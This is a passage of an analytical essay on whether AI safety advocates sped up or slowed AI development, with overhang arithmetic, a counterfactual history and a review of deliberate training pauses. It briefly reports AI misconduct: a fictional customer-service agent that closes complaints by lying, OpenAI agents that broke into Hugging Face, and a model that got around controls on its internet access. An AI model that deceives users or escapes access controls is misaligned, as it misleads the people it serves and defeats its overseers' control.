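Now suppose nobody starts until January 2023, when a company again spends $5 million. Its chips are 1.33³, or about 2.37, times better value, so its first model gets 2.37 times the computation. If spending triples every year as before, the time to reach 1,024 is

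ln(1,024 / 2.37) / ln 4 ≈ 4.4 years

The model arrives in May 2027, 2.4 years late instead of three, so better chips have recovered only a fifth of the delay. Any larger recovery has to come from higher spending. The delayed companies are as rich as they would have been anyway, and they might multiply their spending by six every year once they see results. Computation would then grow eightfold each year.

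| History | First model's computation | Date of the 1,024-fold model | Delay | Time taken by the last 32-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start in 2020, spending triples yearly | 1 | January 2025 | none | 30 months |
| Start in 2023, spending triples yearly | 2.37 | May 2027 | 2.4 years | 30 months |
| Start in 2023, spending grows sixfold yearly | 2.37 | December 2025 | 0.9 years | 20 months |
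| As above, but chips improve by only 15 percent a year before 2023 | 1.52 | February 2026 | 1.1 years | 20 months |

With sixfold growth, the late start postpones the big model by 11 months but also shortens the last stretch, when the systems are most worth studying, by 10 months. Christiano and Altman had this trade-off in mind. With threefold growth, the late start adds 2.4 years before the big model, with no such trade-off.

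Ellen's main objection is that AI companies create the hardware they claim to be using up, because Nvidia expands production in response to their orders. Without that demand, there would have been fewer chips in 2023, and they would have been worse. The last row of the table allows for slower chip improvement, which lengthens the delay by only about two months. The number of chips matters more. Chip factories take years to build, so companies that suddenly wanted six times as much hardware every year might not find it, and their progress would look more like the second row. In the discussion under Ellen's essay, a defender of early scaling accepted that the boom had advanced AI chips, but still thought earlier language models meant a slower takeoff. Ellen admitted that he did not know how to model the effect soundly.

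An early start also takes time away from safety researchers. Whether the extra months with strong models are worth more than the months lost depends on the kind of research. The same defender wanted as much time as possible with systems close to AGI, because he thought alignment methods had to be developed from particular systems. Someone who expects the answer to come from theory independent of any existing model would rather have the 11 months.

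Both men also have to assume that an early start does not speed up later growth. If early products excite investors, spending may grow sixfold in the early history too, in which case AGI would arrive sooner and more abruptly. This is a serious possibility, because the four largest American technology companies nearly tripled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. The overhang argument may have been correct for 2019 but not for the years after ChatGPT.

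### A world in which nobody worried

*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, a 2025 forum essay, presents the overhang argument as a story. In its alternative history, without Yudkowsky's influence, nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Researchers at Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies still invent the transformer and build language models, but regard the models as dull and profitable software. The first large language models appear in 2021 as a minor cloud service.

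In this alternative history, companies spend little on training models with human feedback, so the models are blunt and need careful prompting. Companies use them to negotiate prices and answer customers. In 2025 a telephone company's automated agent learns to close complaints by telling customers that an engineer has already visited. The company apologises, and its suppliers sell it a monitoring dashboard. Around then the big firms notice how much it helps to make models larger, and they start spending billions without announcing it. By 2028 AI runs much of the economy, and people begin to take its dangers seriously when it is probably too late.

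The author says that none of this is evidence, but the dates make the story partly testable. In the quiet world, models on the scale of GPT-3.5 arrive in 2025 and GPT-4 in 2026, both about three years late. Models on the scale of GPT-6 arrive by the beginning of 2027, only a few months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The quiet world's companies get from GPT-4 to GPT-6 in about a year, which took the real companies 42 months. In the invented example above, even sixfold growth in spending shortened the last stretch only from 30 months to 20.

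The author gets such a sharp rise by adding several events that have nothing to do with safety advocates. European regulators push ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, into licensing its technology to other firms, including Nvidia, which owns no chip factories. A model as big as GPT-4 costs several million dollars instead of a hundred million or more, although chips improving at the rate in the example would become only 2.4 times better value in three years. Training sets grow from trillions of tokens to quintillions within months. A quintillion tokens is thousands of times more text than people have ever put on the public web. Without these events, the quiet world would probably stay a year or more behind for much longer.

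The slow start is more plausible than the rapid catch-up, but three years still seems long. Google had already paid for Meena, and Noam Shazeer would have pressed for a giant transformer with or without Yudkowsky.

The commenter who estimated six months to a year similarly argued that technically minded people would have tried to build better chatbots anyway, because thinking machines were already familiar from philosophy classes, science fiction and the chess computer Deep Blue. He saw Yudkowsky as a catalyst who introduced founders to funders, and thought others would have made similar introductions a little later or less well. The essay's author replied that people who argue this way treat technology as predetermined. He asked whether Microsoft and Facebook would really have concentrated on language models, and pointed out that solar and nuclear power had languished for decades.

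Those examples don't fit language models very well. Solar panels languished while they cost far more than coal, but language models had commercial uses in search and translation from the start. The commenter's figure also roughly matches the record of OpenAI's rivals. A delay of one to two years around 2020 could have shrunk to a year or less by 2025 if the late companies had spent faster to catch up.

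The author's argument about caution is stronger. He describes companies that treat each failure as an error rate to reduce and don't consider that a more capable system might fail more dangerously. Another commenter suggested that a firm such as Replika, which sells AI companions, might have harmed users enough to make the public ask what values these systems had, but then doubted this because the actual behaviour of Meta's chatbots had prompted so little action.

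But the author could only remove concern about AI by stipulating that nobody, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, ever starts to worry. The real Hinton became alarmed in 2023 largely because of what the models could do. In a more realistic version of this history, some eminent researchers would still have raised the alarm when they saw similar models, but with less theory to draw on and fewer colleagues who had already spent years on the problem.

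### Deliberate delays

The people accused of speeding up AI have also deliberately delayed it. A fair estimate of their effect has to subtract these delays, though most of them postponed a release rather than the development of a stronger model.

| When | What the company did | How long |
|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages | 9 months |
| August 2022 to March 2023 | OpenAI tested and adjusted GPT-4 after training it | 7 months |
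| February to June 2026 | Anthropic held back its Mythos model | about 4 months |
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at new products | 2 weeks |
| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model | at least 6 weeks |

GPT-2's staged release slowed other people very little. Two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August 2019, three months before OpenAI released it. Nvidia trained a larger model of the same kind that month. OpenAI kept working towards GPT-3 throughout.

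The seven-month wait before GPT-4's release is more substantial, but any company would have needed some of that time to turn a raw model into a product. OpenAI also asked forecasters how the release might speed up the rest of the industry. According to its report on GPT-4's risks, they predicted that waiting another six months and giving the model less publicity would reduce the effect. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March without the extra delay.

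Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced such a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Elon Musk signed the letter and started an AI company, xAI, the same year.

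After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor signed a narrower law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't limit how fast they train new models.

The 2026 pauses went further because they interrupted training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, after its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July. Training stopped again after another of its models got around the controls on its internet access in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says the interruption lasted 11 days. OpenAI later wrote that the interruption had come at a "real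 competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

OpenAI stopped both times because something had gone wrong, but Dario Amodei called Anthropic's delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He had already called for a slower pace in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that safety work needed time to keep up with capabilities. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* explains that the company would use the six-week delay to improve the new model's security and alignment. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller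 experiments continued and would make up some of the lost time.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only the company knew the original date and only the company will decide when its preparations are good enough. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing in October. The post argues that this is evidence the company did move something, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic released new models on 9 November, so the products that brought in money that quarter came out as planned.

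Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to observe a similar wait of 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work.

A wait of *w* days costs less than *w* days of progress, because the older model can still do research in the meantime. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, the delay is

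*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

If a model speeds up research by 10 percent, a 14-day wait sets research back about 1.3 days and a 90-day wait about 8. If the model doubles the speed of research, the same waits set research back 7 and 45 days. The rule would therefore slow research only a little at today's modest gains, but much more if AI started to improve itself rapidly, which is the danger Amodei wants the rule to prevent.

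### Whether the delays make up for the speed

OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's postponement add up to 67 days, or nearly ten weeks. This total overstates the delay, because adding the three together assumes that each one held back the whole field. If one company stops for 11 days and a rival is a week behind, the frontier is delayed by only about a week. Even ten weeks is far less than the one to two years by which OpenAI probably brought forward a model like GPT-3.

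The overhang argument, which defenders of early scaling use to treat the acceleration as mostly temporary, also reduces the ten weeks attributed to pauses. If better chips cancel a fifth of the delay from a late start, they also cancel a fifth of the delay from a pause, because the company resumes with slightly cheaper hardware.

A better defence is that a week in 2026 was worth more to safety researchers than a week in 2019, because by then they had far more staff and could study the kind of systems that worried them. If a late week is worth five early ones, ten late weeks make up for nearly a year of early ones. Christiano's version of the overhang argument rests on the same idea. But this defence only justifies going fast early if the companies slow down later, when researchers' time is more valuable, and by the end of 2026 they had slowed down for only a matter of weeks.

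Amodei partly accepts the charge in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he wrote that the race to the top works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thought Anthropic's record justified the strategy because the company had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic's example draws rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race for better standards. He thought this was a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. Amodei had conceded that a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the case for being first.

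### Company heads who warn of disaster

One possible benefit of safety-minded founders, a greater chance of a complete halt to AI development, would outweigh everything in the table of delays. A participant in a forum discussion argued that such a halt was clearly more likely than if Hassabis, Amodei and Altman had gone into other work. He reasoned that the public listens when the head of a leading AI company says that AI might kill everyone, and he expected that without these three, people at Nvidia, Google and Meta would have been assuring everyone that there was no danger.

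Another participant wrote that famous researchers already knew the arguments about risk and began to take them seriously when they saw systems that impressed them. He thought they would have reacted the same way to equally capable systems a few years later, and that the public could have believed them over the companies. Hinton's change of mind supports him. But a government can more easily ignore eminent scientists when the whole industry contradicts them.

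By late 2026 the warnings had become blunt. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. In November Altman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, although in 2023 he had thought it safest for AGI to come soon. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* found that the two companies' pledges were alerting people well outside Silicon Valley and Washington to the risks.

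However, none of the company heads was asking for a halt. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls building smarter AI imperative. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already used Amodei's argument about rivals to reject any slowdown, saying in September that "we can't pause" because China would not. An official who believes everything the company heads say about AI could reasonably conclude that the United States should hurry.

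Their business interests also weaken them as advocates. The New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of warning the public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point about commercial pressure but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Companies may not be free to slow down together, because competition law could treat their agreement as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to the Chinese version of a UA.News report, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

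The warnings have probably made a legal limit on the pace of AI somewhat more likely, and a full halt only slightly more likely. If the founders' warnings raised the chance of a five-year halt by even 2 percentage points, the expected delay would be 0.02 × 5 years, or about five weeks. Offsetting one year of acceleration would take a 20-point increase.
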